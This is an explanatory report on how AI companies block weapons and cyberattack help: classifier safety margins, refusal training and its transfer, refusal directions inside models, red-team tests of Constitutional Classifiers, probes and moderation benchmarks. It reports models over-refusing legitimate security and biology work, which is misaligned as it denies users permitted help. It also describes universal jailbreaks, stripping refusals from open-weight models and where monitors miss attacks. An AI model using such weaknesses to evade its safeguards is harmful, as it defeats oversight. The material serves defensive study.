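| Benign use | Secure coding, installing patches, analysing logs, studying how existing malware works | Allow |

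Prohibited uses are much more useful to attackers than to defenders, though defenders regularly practise some of them, such as evading detection tools. Anthropic blocks them anyway because they can do great harm and often appear in real attacks.

High-risk dual use covers much of the daily work of security professionals. A penetration tester breaks into an organisation's systems at its request, to find weaknesses before criminals do. The tester and the criminal may type the same thing, but the tester has permission, which the classifier cannot reliably check.

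Requests with similar vocabulary can also fall into different categories. Debugging malware is prohibited, but taking it apart to see how it works is benign. Both requests may contain the same code, and a filter that reacted to alarming words would treat them alike.

These classifiers don't cover fraud and scams without a cyber element, cheating in games, or most cryptocurrency theft. A deceptive email that delivers malware counts as prohibited use, but one that only persuades its victim to send money is left to other safeguards. Anthropic says that separate classifiers block some of these activities and that it doesn't consider others harmful. So even within one company, a rule against scams doesn't automatically cover cyberattacks, although both may involve deceiving the same person.

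### The safety margin

Classifiers make mistakes near any line between safe and dangerous requests, so Anthropic has them also block some requests on the safe side, in a zone it calls the safety margin. A request in this margin is probably harmless, but the classifier blocks it because it doesn't look clearly safe. *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that Anthropic made the margin much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model.

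A simple calculation shows why a company might do this. Let *p* be the chance that a request is harmful, *H* the cost of letting a harmful request through and *C* the cost of blocking a harmless one. Blocking is worthwhile when *pH* is greater than (1 − *p*)*C*, which means when

*p* > *C* / (*C* + *H*)

If letting a harmful request through is four times as bad as blocking a harmless one, the company should block requests with more than a 20% chance of being harmful. If it is a thousand times as bad, the company should block anything above about 0.1%. Nearly all the requests blocked close to that threshold will be harmless, so a moderation team used to the 20% threshold would think the filter was broken.

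Filters built with a safety margin also block some legitimate requests. In *I guardrails di Claude Fable 5 fanno scattare falsi positivi*, Bai (2026) reports that Valentina Palmiotti, a security researcher at IBM X-Force, complained at launch that Fable 5 refused anything even loosely related to cybersecurity, including reading a blog post. Matt Suiche, a security veteran, suspected that the filter was reacting to keywords. Anthropic admitted that the filters were stricter than ideal.

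The margin was even wider in biology, where Anthropic initially blocked almost every query. In one independent test on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, Fable 5's score fell from 93% to 56% when the testers counted refusals as failures, according to *Claude's Benchmark Problems*. The lower score overstates the loss in everyday use, because Anthropic normally passes a blocked request to a less capable model that can still answer it.

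Anthropic has since narrowed the margin. Its August update cut biology interventions by about 85%, mostly by letting through everyday health questions and school-level biology. In September, Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* announced about 60% fewer cyber interventions per session in the company's coding tool. Fable 5.2 followed in November and cut cyber blocks by a further 60% and biology blocks by 40%, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026). If the two cyber reductions compound, about one intervention in six remains, though Anthropic measured them across different sets of products.

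These figures don't show how much of the original margin was unnecessary. A company can reduce blocks by training a more accurate classifier or by permitting more, and Anthropic did both with Fable 5.1. It let users look for software vulnerabilities, which the July rules had restricted, but still diverted penetration testing and exploit writing to other models. If Fable 5.2's safeguards are as robust as its predecessor's, as Anthropic says, then at least the latest reduction in blocks did not weaken protection.

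### A line that moves

Anthropic's rules classify finding a vulnerability as high-risk if only Fable can find it. Once other widely available tools can find the same flaw, finding it becomes low-risk, and Anthropic would rather let defenders find and fix it.

The company's draft scale for rating jailbreaks uses the same logic. It scores how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many different tasks it works on, how easily someone can turn it into an attack, and how easily they can obtain it. The total gives a severity level from 0 to 4, but if the attacker gains nothing beyond existing tools, the scoring stops and the level is 0.

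Anthropic illustrates this with Log4Shell, a serious flaw in widely used logging software that became public in December 2021. If someone had jailbroken a model that month and used it to find Log4Shell when no other tool could, the jailbreak would have received a higher severity rating. A jailbreak that produced the same answer today would provide no gain and have zero severity, because every scanner already detects the flaw.

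Offensive content is still harmful when it is available elsewhere. A slur is no more acceptable because other websites publish it, and each new copy of an abuse image harms the victim again. A moderation team revises its rules as language and social standards change, but it doesn't need to test its competitors' products to know whether an image is abusive.

For cyber rules, comparing models can determine how serious a breach is judged to be. Amazon researchers got past Fable 5's safeguards and had it identify several software flaws, which led to the model's temporary suspension in June 2026. Anthropic repeated the work with other models and found that several weaker ones could identify the same flaws. In the one case where Fable 5 had demonstrated how to exploit a flaw, every model Anthropic tested could do the same. Anthropic concluded that the researchers had reached only into the safety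 margin, but it still trained a new classifier that blocks the method more than 99% of the time. The classifier also raises more false alarms in routine coding.

A company that measures danger against what is already available has good reason to relax its rules when a rival's model catches up, because blocking help that anyone can get elsewhere mostly inconveniences defenders. But if every company does this, the one with the weakest safeguards sets the standard for the rest.

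### Biology, and rules about who is asking

Anthropic's cyber list ranks requests by danger, while the Frontier Model Forum's taxonomy for biology groups safeguards by what they do: remove dangerous knowledge from the model, shape its behaviour, detect misuse, control access, or support outside defences such as screening DNA orders.

Dual use limits several of these measures. Filtering virology out of the training data may also remove knowledge that vaccine developers need, and monitors may miss a harmful project that someone has split into harmless-looking requests. The Forum reports that developers have only theorised about training specialised biological design tools to withhold dangerous outputs, partly because dangerous outputs are hard to define.

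Anthropic's own rule for biology is still broad. After the August update, Fable 5 continued to divert requests in virology, toxicology and molecular design to Opus 5, a less capable model. Because the rule covers whole fields of research, it avoids many difficult judgements about individual requests, but most professional users do not get Fable 5's help in those fields.

Wybitul proposes moderating answers based on verified facts about the user as well as the content. Experts would sort sensitive topics into categories and decide what proof of identity or training each requires. In his example for pathogen biology, basic knowledge stays open to everyone, gene-editing protocols require an identity check, and detailed questions about viral surface proteins require a biosafety certificate. When the model begins an answer in a restricted category, the system would check the user's credentials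 and then release the answer, log it for review, or refuse.

Verification seems a clear improvement for requests that a company already refuses, because it gives legitimate users a way to get an answer. The benefit is less clear for requests that the company currently allows, because some people would have to prove who they are to get help they now receive freely. Wybitul estimates that requiring verification for every pathogen-related query would affect only 0.85% of traffic. But the burden would fall unevenly, since a virologist might face a check on nearly every query.

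Who is behind a request can affect whether an AI company blocks it. Mint's *AI for bioweapons?* reports that Anthropic blocked a request for help with a grant application for research to make the chikungunya virus more transmissible and better at evading immunity. Such work could lead to better vaccines. Anthropic was suspicious partly because a military research institute was to carry it out, although the application suggested that the researchers were civilians.

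Verification has weaknesses. People can steal identities, some countries don't issue the relevant certificates, and a record linking names to sensitive questions is a privacy risk. The proposal reduces the guesswork about users, but virologists are still needed to write the categories. Anthropic already applies a version of the idea by offering vetted users Mythos, which has the same underlying model as Fable but looser safeguards.

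### Doesn't all moderation depend on context?

Moderators could fairly object that they have always dealt with context. A newspaper may quote a slur to report on a hate crime, a hospital leaflet may show a bare breast, and a satirist may praise a dictator without meaning it. Exceptions for cases like these make up much of the text of moderation policies.

Moderators also face borderline cases. Majumdar and colleagues examined Bluesky posts on which two AI models disagreed, and two of the researchers independently chose which model's decision was better. Their kappa, a measure of agreement that corrects for chance, was only 0.27. When one model had called a post rude and the other had called it safe, the researchers agreed on the better decision just 40% of the time. They judged each post without the surrounding conversation, which might have settled some cases.

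Rules on offensive content and rules on dangerous help are similar to draft, since both need exceptions, borderline examples and a way to handle disputes. But when a moderator lacks context, the platform can often supply it from the conversation, the caption or the account's other posts, and an ordinary reader can then make a reasonable judgement. A chatbot company may have the whole conversation and still not know whether a penetration tester has permission or what a biologist plans to do with an answer, and someone with bad intentions has good reason to lie about both.

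Fraud and the grooming of children are closer to dual use than hate speech is. A scammer's email can be as polite as a bank's, and an adult's friendly message to a child may be innocent or the beginning of abuse. Investigators in these areas routinely ask what a person is trying to achieve, and they expect to be lied to. Their experience is probably more useful to a team writing rules about weapons than experience with offensive language. The team would still need a virologist or a security engineer to explain what an answer would make possible, as well as current tests of what people can already get from other models.

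## Refusal training: whether learning to decline one request teaches a model to decline another

A company can train a model to decline requests that break its rules. No set of training examples covers everything users might ask, so the company relies on the model to apply what it has learned to unfamiliar requests. How well the model does this determines whether training it to decline hateful or sexual requests also leads it to decline requests about weapons.

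### How developers train a model to refuse

In the simplest method, the developer collects harmful requests, pairs each with the answer the model should give, and adjusts the model's parameters to make such answers more likely. *Understanding and Preserving Safety in Fine-Tuned LLMs* (2026) gives examples from a set covering 11 categories of harm, including a question about counterfeiting money at home paired with a short answer that declines and recommends lawful methods. Developers also mix in harmless requests with helpful answers so that the model doesn't learn to refuse too much.

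Some of these sets contain little about catastrophic misuse. The one in *Think Before Refusal* (2025) has seven groups: violent crimes, hate and discrimination, privacy violations, fake news, sexual content, suicide and self-harm, and guns and illegal weapons. None is specifically about biology or hacking.

Developers can also have a model write the refusals. In Anthropic's Constitutional AI method, a model answers a harmful request, criticises its answer against a list of written principles and then revises it. *Emergent alignment and the projectability of ethical personas* (Del Pinal, Lee and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who asks whether morning or night is better for stealing from a convenience store. The first answer discusses customer traffic and security cameras. The revised answer is a refusal, which the developer uses as training data.

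Preference learning and reinforcement learning usually come next. They train the model on judgements of its own answers, which corrects the mistakes it makes, even those unlike anything in the example set.

Deliberative alignment, a newer method that OpenAI introduced in 2024, teaches a model the text of a safety policy and trains it to reason about how the policy applies before answering. This could help with unfamiliar requests, because a policy can state a principle that covers cases unlike any training example. But the policy still has to cover weapons, and the model has to recognize when a request falls under it.

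### Training on harassment, testing on weapons

Del Pinal and colleagues tested transfer directly. They started with a version of Mistral-7B, a small open-weight model, that had been trained to be helpful but not to refuse. From it they trained new versions on 1,000 examples each, half of them ordinary helpful answers and half revised answers to harmful requests. Some versions were trained on harmful requests of every kind, some only on harassment, and some only on requests about illegal acts. For each of these three sets of requests, they trained four variants, whose revised answers followed different ethical principles.

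To keep chemistry and biology out of the harassment examples, the researchers had two AI models check 700 candidates and removed the two examples that at least one model flagged. They then gave every version 240 harmful requests and had another model judge the answers. The table shows how often the models gave harmful answers, averaged over the four variants.

| Test requests | Before refusal training | Harassment examples only | Illegal-act examples only | Examples of every kind |
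|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Chemical and biological (42) | 97.6% | 39.3% | 9.0% | 10.1% |
| Cybercrime (52) | 89.2% | 32.5% | 15.4% | 12.4% |
| Harassment (21) | 85.7% | 6.2% | 9.8% | 4.1% |

Training the model to refuse harassment requests gave it about two-thirds as much protection against chemical and biological requests as broad training did. But it still answered about two in five of those chemical and biological requests harmfully, roughly four times as many as after broad training.

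Refusals learned from the examples of illegal acts carried over much better, and on chemical and biological requests those examples worked about as well as broad training. The researchers had screened them only for misinformation, so some may have involved chemicals or hacking. Still, *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers* (2024) also found that training on a broad category such as illegal activities protected other categories more than training on a narrow one such as cybercrime. It used a related method, which disrupts a model's internal processing when the model starts to produce harmful content. In *C-ΔΘ* (2026), models edited to refuse one category also refused more in neighbouring ones, and the effect was strongest in the larger models.

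Del Pinal and colleagues tested a small, old model with direct requests and did not try to jailbreak it. Their chemical and biological category is also broad enough to include a question about where to buy party drugs. A model could learn to refuse that question from general examples of bad behaviour without learning anything about pathogens.

Tests of commercial models give rougher evidence but use harder questions. In *BioTIER*, Marshall, Medeiros and colleagues (2026) asked 52 models 398 questions about high-risk biology that they believed models should refuse to answer for the general public. DeepSeek-V3.1 refused 5.6% of the time and Claude Sonnet 4.6 refused 96.4%. Only ten questions were consistently refused by every model.

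The differences within companies are more informative than the ranking. OpenAI's GPT-4 series, which had been through years of everyday safety work, refused about 11% to 26% of the time, compared with roughly 47% to 73% for the GPT-5 series. Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 refused 41.1% of the time, less than the company's Sonnet 4.6. Marshall and colleagues attribute the gap to extra protections that Anthropic applied to its most capable models. The refusal rate of Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro rose from 45.5% to 73.5% between May and July 2026, when Google began blocking requests with a filter outside the model.

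These scores combine filter blocks with the model's own refusals, and a company might reasonably let a weaker model answer more requests because its answers give little uplift. Even so, the large gains seem to have come when companies worked specifically on biology. If everyday refusal training had been enough, the older models would have scored much higher.

### One direction or several

Interpretability research, which examines what happens inside a model, offers an explanation for why training a model to refuse one kind of request can lead it to refuse others. As a model processes a request, each of its layers produces thousands of numbers. Researchers treat these numbers as the coordinates of a point in space, and a direction in that space can correspond to a property of the text or of the answer the model is about to give.

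In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) found a single direction for refusal in the internal activations of each chat model they studied. Suppressing it largely stopped the models from refusing 100 harmful test instructions on varied topics, and strengthening it made them refuse harmless requests. This suggests that the models did not have separate mechanisms for refusing hate speech and weapons requests.

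Wollschläger and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, later found families of directions that control refusal. They describe each family as a cone, which contains every mixture of a few basic directions in non-negative amounts, and they found cones with up to five dimensions in all the models they tested. This is evidence against a single direction controlling refusal, but it doesn't mean that each topic has its own direction, because every direction in a cone affects refusal in general.

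Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026), in *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, found a direction for each of 11 kinds of refusal, including refusals of hate speech, help with crime, and questions too vague to answer. They measured how similar the directions were on a scale where 1 means identical and 0 means unrelated. Typical pairs scored between 0.4 and 0.6, but the directions for safety-related refusals were more similar to one another than to the rest.

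When Joad and colleagues suppressed the direction for general safety refusals, refusals of other harmful content also fell sharply, but models still declined about 30% to 50% of requests that were vague or beyond their abilities. They concluded that refusals share a common core, with many specialised features that mostly affect their phrasing.

Orgad, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism*, found that disabling between one parameter in 200,000 and one in 100,000 greatly reduced models' harmful answers, even under jailbreaks, and left most other abilities intact. Parameters identified from malware requests alone also mattered for hate speech, sexual content and instructions for physical harm. The models still had the underlying knowledge, and further training could largely restore the harmful answers.

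These findings make transfer plausible, but the evidence is indirect. The models studied had generally learned to refuse many kinds of request before researchers examined their internals, so a shared refusal mechanism doesn't show that training on one kind of request would have been enough to produce it.

### Protection that spreads can also fail together

If a model refuses hate speech and cyberattack requests through the same mechanism, weakening one kind of refusal may weaken the other. In *From Narrow Unlearning to Emergent Misalignment*, Mushtaq, Ramakrishna and colleagues (2025) tested this in two models of about seven billion parameters each. They weakened refusals in one category and checked whether refusals in six others changed.

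Weakening a broad category called "safety" reduced refusals of cybersecurity requests from 67% to 10% in the Mistral model and from 93% to 13% in the Qwen model. It also reduced Mistral's refusals of prompts involving religious bias from 96.5% to 39.5%.

Weakening cybersecurity refusals did much less damage to refusals in other categories. Both models still refused at least 99% of toxic requests, although Mistral's refusals in the broad safety category fell from 94% to 64%. Refusals on other topics therefore seem to strengthen most when a model learns to refuse a broad category, and to weaken most when it loses those refusals.

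A company could cause this by accident. If users mock its chatbot for being prudish and it retrains the model to refuse less, the change might also weaken refusals of cyber requests, and no user would complain about that. Mushtaq and colleagues went much further than an ordinary product update would, so their figures don't show how likely this is. They found that including refusals from the other categories in the same training was a partial remedy, leaving cybersecurity refusals at 69.5% in Mistral and 55% in Qwen. A company can only do this if it knows which categories to protect, so it needs to retest weapons refusals even after changes unrelated to weapons.

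The shared refusal mechanism also makes a universal jailbreak possible in principle. A trick that acts on that mechanism rather than on the topic may work both on a request for an insult and on a request for help building a weapon.

### Blunt requests and ordinary science

A model has to recognise a request as harmful before it can refuse it on those grounds, and the two abilities are partly separate. *Minionese* (2026) summarises work by Zhao and colleagues (2025), who found that models represent harmfulness and refusal differently. A jailbreak can suppress the refusal while the model still represents the request as harmful. A model with a working refusal mechanism can also fail to use it because nothing in the request looks harmful.

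Everyday refusal training probably helps least when a dangerous request looks ordinary. The purpose of a request for a racist speech is clear from its wording, so training on such requests does not prepare a model to distinguish a dangerous step in a research project from an ordinary laboratory task.

*BioSecBench-Refusal* (Wintermute, Bhasin and colleagues, 2026) tested this with two sets of tasks for AI agents. The first set had 61 routine tasks drawn from published research. One was to design molecules that bind to a cobra toxin, which resembles work on antivenom. The second set had 46 tasks that concealed a hazard. In one, the user politely asks for help producing a protein, and the agent can only tell that the protein is toxic by inspecting the attached file.

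Across 16 combinations of model and agent software, refusal rates ranged from 7% to 74% on routine, legitimate tasks and from 1% to 62% on hazardous ones. Nearly every combination refused the legitimate tasks more often. Combinations that refused more of one set also refused more of the other, with a correlation of 0.91, which suggests that they were mostly reacting to wording.

The test was deliberately hard in this way, since the routine tasks used many alarming words and the hazardous ones avoided them. Most refusals also came from the providers' filters, before the model did any reasoning. GPT-5.5, for example, declined only 4% of the routine tasks itself, while OpenAI's filter blocked 40%.

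Weidener, Brkić and colleagues (2026), in *RefusalBench*, controlled for wording more tightly. They wrote 47 protein-design tasks in three versions each, changing only the biological target, from a harmless human protein to one from a dangerous organism or a toxin. To measure how well each of 19 models told the versions apart, they used Youden's *J*, which in this setting amounts to:

*J* = share of high-risk versions refused − share of harmless versions refused

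A model that refuses everything has a *J* of 0, as does one that refuses nothing. Grok 4.20 had the highest *J*, 0.787, although it ranked seventh by how often it refused. Claude Opus 4.7 scored 65% lower than earlier versions without refusing more of the high-risk prompts. A high *J* isn't always desirable, because designing a protein that binds to a toxin may be the first step towards a treatment.

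Models can sometimes recognize a harmful request despite innocent wording. *ABC-Bench* (2026) includes a task worded to hide its purpose, which is to get around the safety checks on DNA orders. Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 refused it every time. So the difficulty of recognizing disguised requests isn't permanent, but overcoming it takes knowledge of the biology and probably training on this kind of case.

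### Refusals in models that anyone can modify

Refusals also have to withstand attempts to remove them, and in open-weight models they often don't. Steph Guerra's team at RAND tested several of these models in 2026 and found their capabilities "quite comparable" to those of frontier models. Removing their safeguards was "pretty trivial and low-cost", and Guerra thinks many capable actors could do it.

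Many open-weight models refuse little. The best of those that Marshall and colleagues tested, OpenAI's GPT-oss 120B, refused 47.1% of the high-risk biology questions. SecureBio's *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER* estimates that closed models are only about four months ahead of open ones in capability, so people refused by a closed model may soon be able to get the same help from an open one. Developers of open-weight models also do little testing for these risks before release. Paskov, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Open-Weight AI Models Require Proportional Evaluation Approaches*, reviewed 37 families of open-weight models and found that only one met all the evaluation standards they propose, while most met none.

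The developer of an open-weight model has to assume that a determined user can remove its refusals, whether they came from training on hate speech or from careful work by virologists. The virologists' work should help the model recognise more of the dangerous requests, and both kinds of refusal may still deter casual misuse. But only a company that hosts its own model can back up refusals with separate classifiers and account bans.

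Developers can instead try to keep the knowledge out of the model. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) tested this by filtering material about biological threats out of the training data. The resulting 6.9-billion-parameter models resisted up to 10,000 steps of further training on such material and lost no measurable ability in unrelated areas. They could still use dangerous information if it was in the prompt or if they had a search tool.

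## Classifiers for everyday abuse and classifiers for weapons and cyberattacks

A company that hosts its own model can back up the model's refusals with a classifier, which a jailbreak aimed at the model may not defeat. Content moderation teams have used classifiers for years, and anyone can download or rent a general-purpose one. The practical question is whether a company that already runs a moderation classifier needs another for weapons and cyberattacks, and how much new work that would take.

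### How a general moderation classifier works

A moderation classifier starts with a list of categories. *BELLS-O* (Waibl, Michalak and Mariaccia, 2026), which compares classifiers from 17 developers, uses 11: hate speech, sexual content, harm to minors, self-harm, physical harm, manipulation (which includes scams and misinformation), privacy violations, other illegal activities, cheating and spam, cyberattacks, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) threats.

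The developer then collects labelled examples, with harmful texts from each category and plenty of harmless ones, and trains a model to give every text a score *s* between 0 and 1. Training pushes the score towards 1 on the harmful examples and towards 0 on the harmless ones. Finally the developer picks a threshold τ, and the system blocks a text when

*s* > τ

A lower classifier threshold catches more harmful texts but also blocks more harmless ones. Better training improves this trade-off, but someone still has to choose the threshold.

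The choice of how to treat borderline texts can matter as much as a classifier's training. Qwen3Guard, an open-weight classifier, labels texts "controversial" when they are neither clearly safe nor clearly unsafe. When Waibl and colleagues counted "controversial" as harmful, its larger version caught 94.9% of harmful requests. It would have caught 82.3% if they had let those texts through.

Instead of training a classifier, a company can also ask a general-purpose language model whether a text is harmful. The best general-purpose models did about as well as the best specialised classifiers on plain requests, but the specialised ones were typically about five times faster. Speed matters a lot when a check runs on every message while the user waits.

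### Anthropic's first Constitutional Classifiers

Anthropic built its Constitutional Classifiers to stop universal jailbreaks from extracting help with CBRN weapons. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes a method that begins with a "constitution", a written list of what the classifiers should allow, such as recipes for mustard, and what they should block, such as recipes for mustard gas.

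Claude then writes many requests and answers, some that these rules allow and some that they forbid. Anthropic translates them into other languages and rewrites some in the style of known jailbreaks, so that the classifiers train on many ways of asking for the same thing. A contractor also supplies harmless questions to train the classifiers not to flag ordinary users. Synthetic examples are especially useful for weapons because an AI company sees very few real attempts to make a pathogen, whereas a social network has millions of real insults to train on.

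Anthropic trained two classifiers on this material. One screened the user's request, and the other screened the model's answer as the model wrote it and could cut off a harmful answer partway.

In results from early 2025, Anthropic tested 10,000 synthetic jailbreak prompts on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Classifiers reduced the share that succeeded from 86% to 4.4%. They also increased computing costs by 23.7% and raised the refusal rate on users' requests by 0.38 percentage points, though the rise in refusals was not statistically significant in a sample of 5,000 conversations.

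Anthropic also had people test the system, offering up to $15,000 to anyone who could get a prototype to answer ten forbidden questions with a single jailbreak. None of the 183 active participants succeeded in two months and more than 3,000 hours of trying. But the prototype refused so many harmless requests that Anthropic doubted it was practical.

Anthropic then put the improved version online for a week in February 2025, with eight questions about chemical weapons. No participant got through all eight in the first five days. Four had done so by the end of the week, and Anthropic judged that one of them had used a universal jailbreak. The 339 participants who answered at least one question together spent about 3,700 hours on the test.

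The demonstration was easier for attackers than real life in two ways. They learned immediately from an automated grader whether an answer was detailed enough, whereas a real attacker would have to try the instructions to learn whether they worked. Anthropic also left the classifiers unchanged all week, although a company under real attack would update them. Even so, one complete success among hundreds of skilled attackers is a serious failure when the subject is chemical weapons, though a team moderating everyday abuse could tolerate it.

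### The 2026 version

Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, rebuilt the system to make it both harder to fool and cheaper to run.

They first merged the two classifiers into one that evaluates the whole exchange, because an answer that looks harmless by itself can be plainly harmful given the question that produced it. The new "exchange classifier" checks the request first, then checks the answer alongside it as the model writes.

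Cunningham and colleagues paid testers to try to get answers to eight CBRN questions. They counted an attack as a high-risk vulnerability if it got answers to more than five of the questions, each with at least half the detail that an unprotected model would give. Testers found such vulnerabilities about half as often per attempt with the exchange classifier as with the earlier design, but the exchange classifier needed 50% more computing.

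To reduce computation, a cascade used a small classifier to screen all the traffic and pass roughly 10% of it to a classifier about three times as large. The small classifier could raise many false alarms, because each one only used some extra computing time and the user never noticed it. Together with other engineering improvements, the cascade cut computation by a factor of 5.4 and left the rate of vulnerabilities almost unchanged. Expert testers outside the paid programme still found universal jailbreaks for the cascade, though they needed automated tools and a great deal of effort.

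For the final version, a probe took over the screening. A probe is a tiny detector that reads the main model's internal states, the thousands of numbers that the model produces for each token (a word or part of a word). A linear probe multiplies each number by a learned weight, adds up the results and turns the total into a score:

*s* = σ(*w* · *a* + *b*)

Here *a* is the list of internal numbers, *w* is the list of weights, *b* is a constant, and σ is a function that maps any number to a value between 0 and 1.

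The model already computes *a* to write its answer, so the probe adds almost no computation. In an example from Cunningham and colleagues, a probe on a model with 27 billion parameters needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token, while a separate classifier with four billion parameters needs about 8 billion, some 21,000 times as many.

A probe that judges an answer before it is finished must be trained carefully, because the labels apply to whole exchanges and a harmful exchange often opens harmlessly. If training penalised every low score in a harmful exchange, the probe would learn to flag ordinary openings. Cunningham and colleagues therefore gave the most weight to the passages that the probe scored as most likely to be harmful. They also averaged its scores over 16 tokens so that a single odd word wouldn't trigger a block.

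The probe made different mistakes from the separate classifiers, even though all of them had learned from the same kind of data. Its scores agreed less with the classifiers' scores than the classifiers agreed with each other, and combining a probe with a classifier worked better than combining two classifiers. When safeguards are stacked, making different mistakes may matter as much as saving compute.

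The finished system uses the probe to screen all traffic and passes about 5.5% of it to a larger classifier. It then combines the two scores, giving slightly more weight to the probe's.

| Design | Computing cost (earlier design = 100) | High-risk vulnerabilities found | Refusals on real traffic |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Separate classifiers for requests and answers | 100 | 13 in 695,000 attempts | 0.073% |
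| One classifier for the whole exchange | 150 | 2 in 226,000 attempts | 0.038% |
| Cascade of two classifiers | 27.8 | 5 in 569,000 attempts | 0.036% |
| Probe, then probe and classifier together | 3.5 | 1 in 198,000 attempts | 0.050% |

Testers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the final system without finding a universal jailbreak. They found one high-risk vulnerability, which took 30 hours to discover. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* estimates that protecting Claude Opus 4 with the system would require about 1% more computing.

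The drop in computation is the clearest of these gains. The gain in security is less certain because testers found only one vulnerability. At the earlier design's rate, 198,000 attempts would have turned up 3.7 high-risk vulnerabilities on average, but there would still have been about a 12% chance of finding one or none if the attempts were independent. Testers' skills and rewards also varied between rounds.

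The final system flagged 0.05% of the traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5 in December 2025. That is about a third less than the 0.073% of production traffic that the earlier design refused in the newer comparison, though the two intermediate designs refused less than the final one. Anthropic reports an 87% drop because it compares the final system with the original figure of 0.38%, which came from a small sample and was not statistically significant.

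The savings could change which models get this protection. A company that has to pay almost a quarter more for computing has a good reason to run weapons classifiers only on its most dangerous models. If the extra cost were 1%, it could run them on nearly all its models.

### Google's probes and OpenAI's topic filter

*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes how Google trained probes on the internal states of Gemini 2.5 Flash to recognise requests for help with a cyberattack. Google has since put probes based on this work into its public products.

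Requests for help with cyberattacks are hard to classify because they resemble everyday security work and, to some extent, everyday programming. Cybersecurity experts therefore supplied examples of both real requests for attacks and "hard negatives", which are harmless requests that look like attacks. One hard negative is a request to explain how attackers exploited a software flaw in the 2017 breach of the credit agency Equifax.

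Kramár and colleagues also made their choice of threshold unusually explicit. They picked the one that minimised a weighted average of the error rates on their validation data, and later used the same formula to score the detectors on separate test data:

weighted error = Σ *wᵢeᵢ* / Σ *wᵢ*

Each *eᵢ* is an error rate and each *wᵢ* is its weight. False alarms on ordinary traffic had a weight of 50, missed attacks 5, and false alarms on hard negatives 2. One extra percentage point of false alarms on ordinary traffic therefore counted as much as ten extra points of missed attacks.

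This priority makes sense for a safeguard against serious attacks because real attacks are so rare that even a low false-alarm rate affects far more people than the attackers do. Security professionals fare worst, because the formula gives a false alarm on their kind of request only one twenty-fifth the weight of a false alarm on anyone else's. They have the same problem elsewhere. OpenAI warned at the launch of GPT-6 Astra that its extra checks could "slow, pause, or stop legitimate work", including defensive cybersecurity, as Bensinger (2026) reports in *OpenAI launches Astra, its most advanced AI model yet*.

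Kramár and colleagues selected a probe that missed 8.6% of short attack requests. Gemini 2.5 Flash missed the same share when they used it as a classifier, but the probe cost less than a ten-thousandth as much. When Flash handled the 8% of cases where the probe was least certain, the two together made fewer errors than either did alone, though the margins of error were wide.

Long prompts caused the most trouble. A simple probe that averaged its score over the whole text missed 99% of attack requests in very long prompts, because the harmless text outweighed the harmful part. The selected probe, which instead bases its score on the most suspicious short stretch, missed only 3%, but it missed 26% of attacks that developed over several turns of a conversation. Kramár and colleagues caution that their methods do little against attackers who adapt to the defence.

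An early OpenAI defence against biological misuse was a "reasoning monitor" on o3 and o4-mini, which could prompt the models to withhold advice on biological and chemical threats, according to CADE Project's *OpenAI deploys new safeguards for AI models to curb biothreat risks*. OpenAI's *Preparing for future AI capabilities in biology* (2025) describes monitors that run continuously across the company's products. They block unsafe answers and can start an automated review, followed by a human one if necessary.

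As Cunningham and colleagues point out, the first stage of OpenAI's two-tier system screens for something different from Anthropic's. It is a fast filter that only determines whether a conversation is about biology, and a classifier that uses more compute then judges the conversations that are. Recognising a topic is much easier than recognising bad intentions, and any competent moderation team could build such a filter, but it sends every student's biology homework to the second tier. Anthropic's probe tries to pick out the suspicious conversations directly, so fewer need a second look, but a mistake in the first stage can let a dangerous one through without further checks.

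OpenAI still treats biology as high-risk. Its system card for GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol, quoted by the blogger thezvi in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, rates both models "High" for biological and chemical capabilities and calls their safeguards OpenAI's strongest so far. OpenAI also keeps monitoring vetted users with trusted access.

### How ordinary moderation models handle weapons requests

Developers run these purpose-built classifiers only with their own models, so outsiders can't compare them directly with those on the open market. Waibl and colleagues left Constitutional Classifiers out of their tests for this reason, but the tests do show how ordinary moderation systems handle weapons requests.

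They evaluated 33 systems, 24 of them on harmful requests. Each of the 24 received 100 harmful requests in each of the 11 categories, along with 300 harmless ones. Some were classifiers trained for moderation, and others were general language models with a brief instruction to say whether a request was harmful. The table gives the average for all 24 and the results for five of them.

| Share of harmful requests caught | CBRN | Cyber | Sexual content | Manipulation |
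|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Average of 24 systems | 90.5% | 85.9% | 86.5% | 74.4% |
| Qwen3Guard 8B | 100% | 99% | 100% | 93% |
| gpt-oss-120b (general model) | 99.4% | 99% | 92.2% | 95.8% |
| omni-moderation | 88% | 90% | 68% | 38% |
| Llama Guard 4 | 77.4% | 86% | 80% | 50% |
| analyze-text | 51% | 7% | 93% | 26% |

On average, the systems caught CBRN requests slightly more often than requests for sexual content, and much more often than requests for scams and other manipulation. The order was the same when they screened answers instead of requests. They caught 93.4% of harmful CBRN answers, 85.6% of sexual ones and 77.9% of manipulative ones. These results suggest that ordinary moderation does not, as a rule, leave weapons uncovered.

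The result for gpt-oss-120b is especially good evidence of transfer, because the model caught nearly every CBRN request even though its instruction didn't mention weapons or any other category. In a separate trial, Waibl and colleagues compared this short instruction with a longer one that listed all 11 categories. Three of the four models they tried were less accurate with the list. Models seem to need no specialised rules to recognise a blunt request for a weapon.

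The evidence from the systems trained for moderation is weaker because their developers may have included examples about weapons in the training data. If they did, the scores show that one system can cover both kinds of harm, but not that learning about one helped with the other.

A product that catches most visible abuse may still offer little protection against cyberattacks. The analyze-text system caught 93% of requests for sexual content and 90% of hate speech, the outputs most likely to embarrass a company, but only 7% of cyberattack requests. Waibl and colleagues ran it only once and call the result indicative, but a gap that large is unlikely to be chance.

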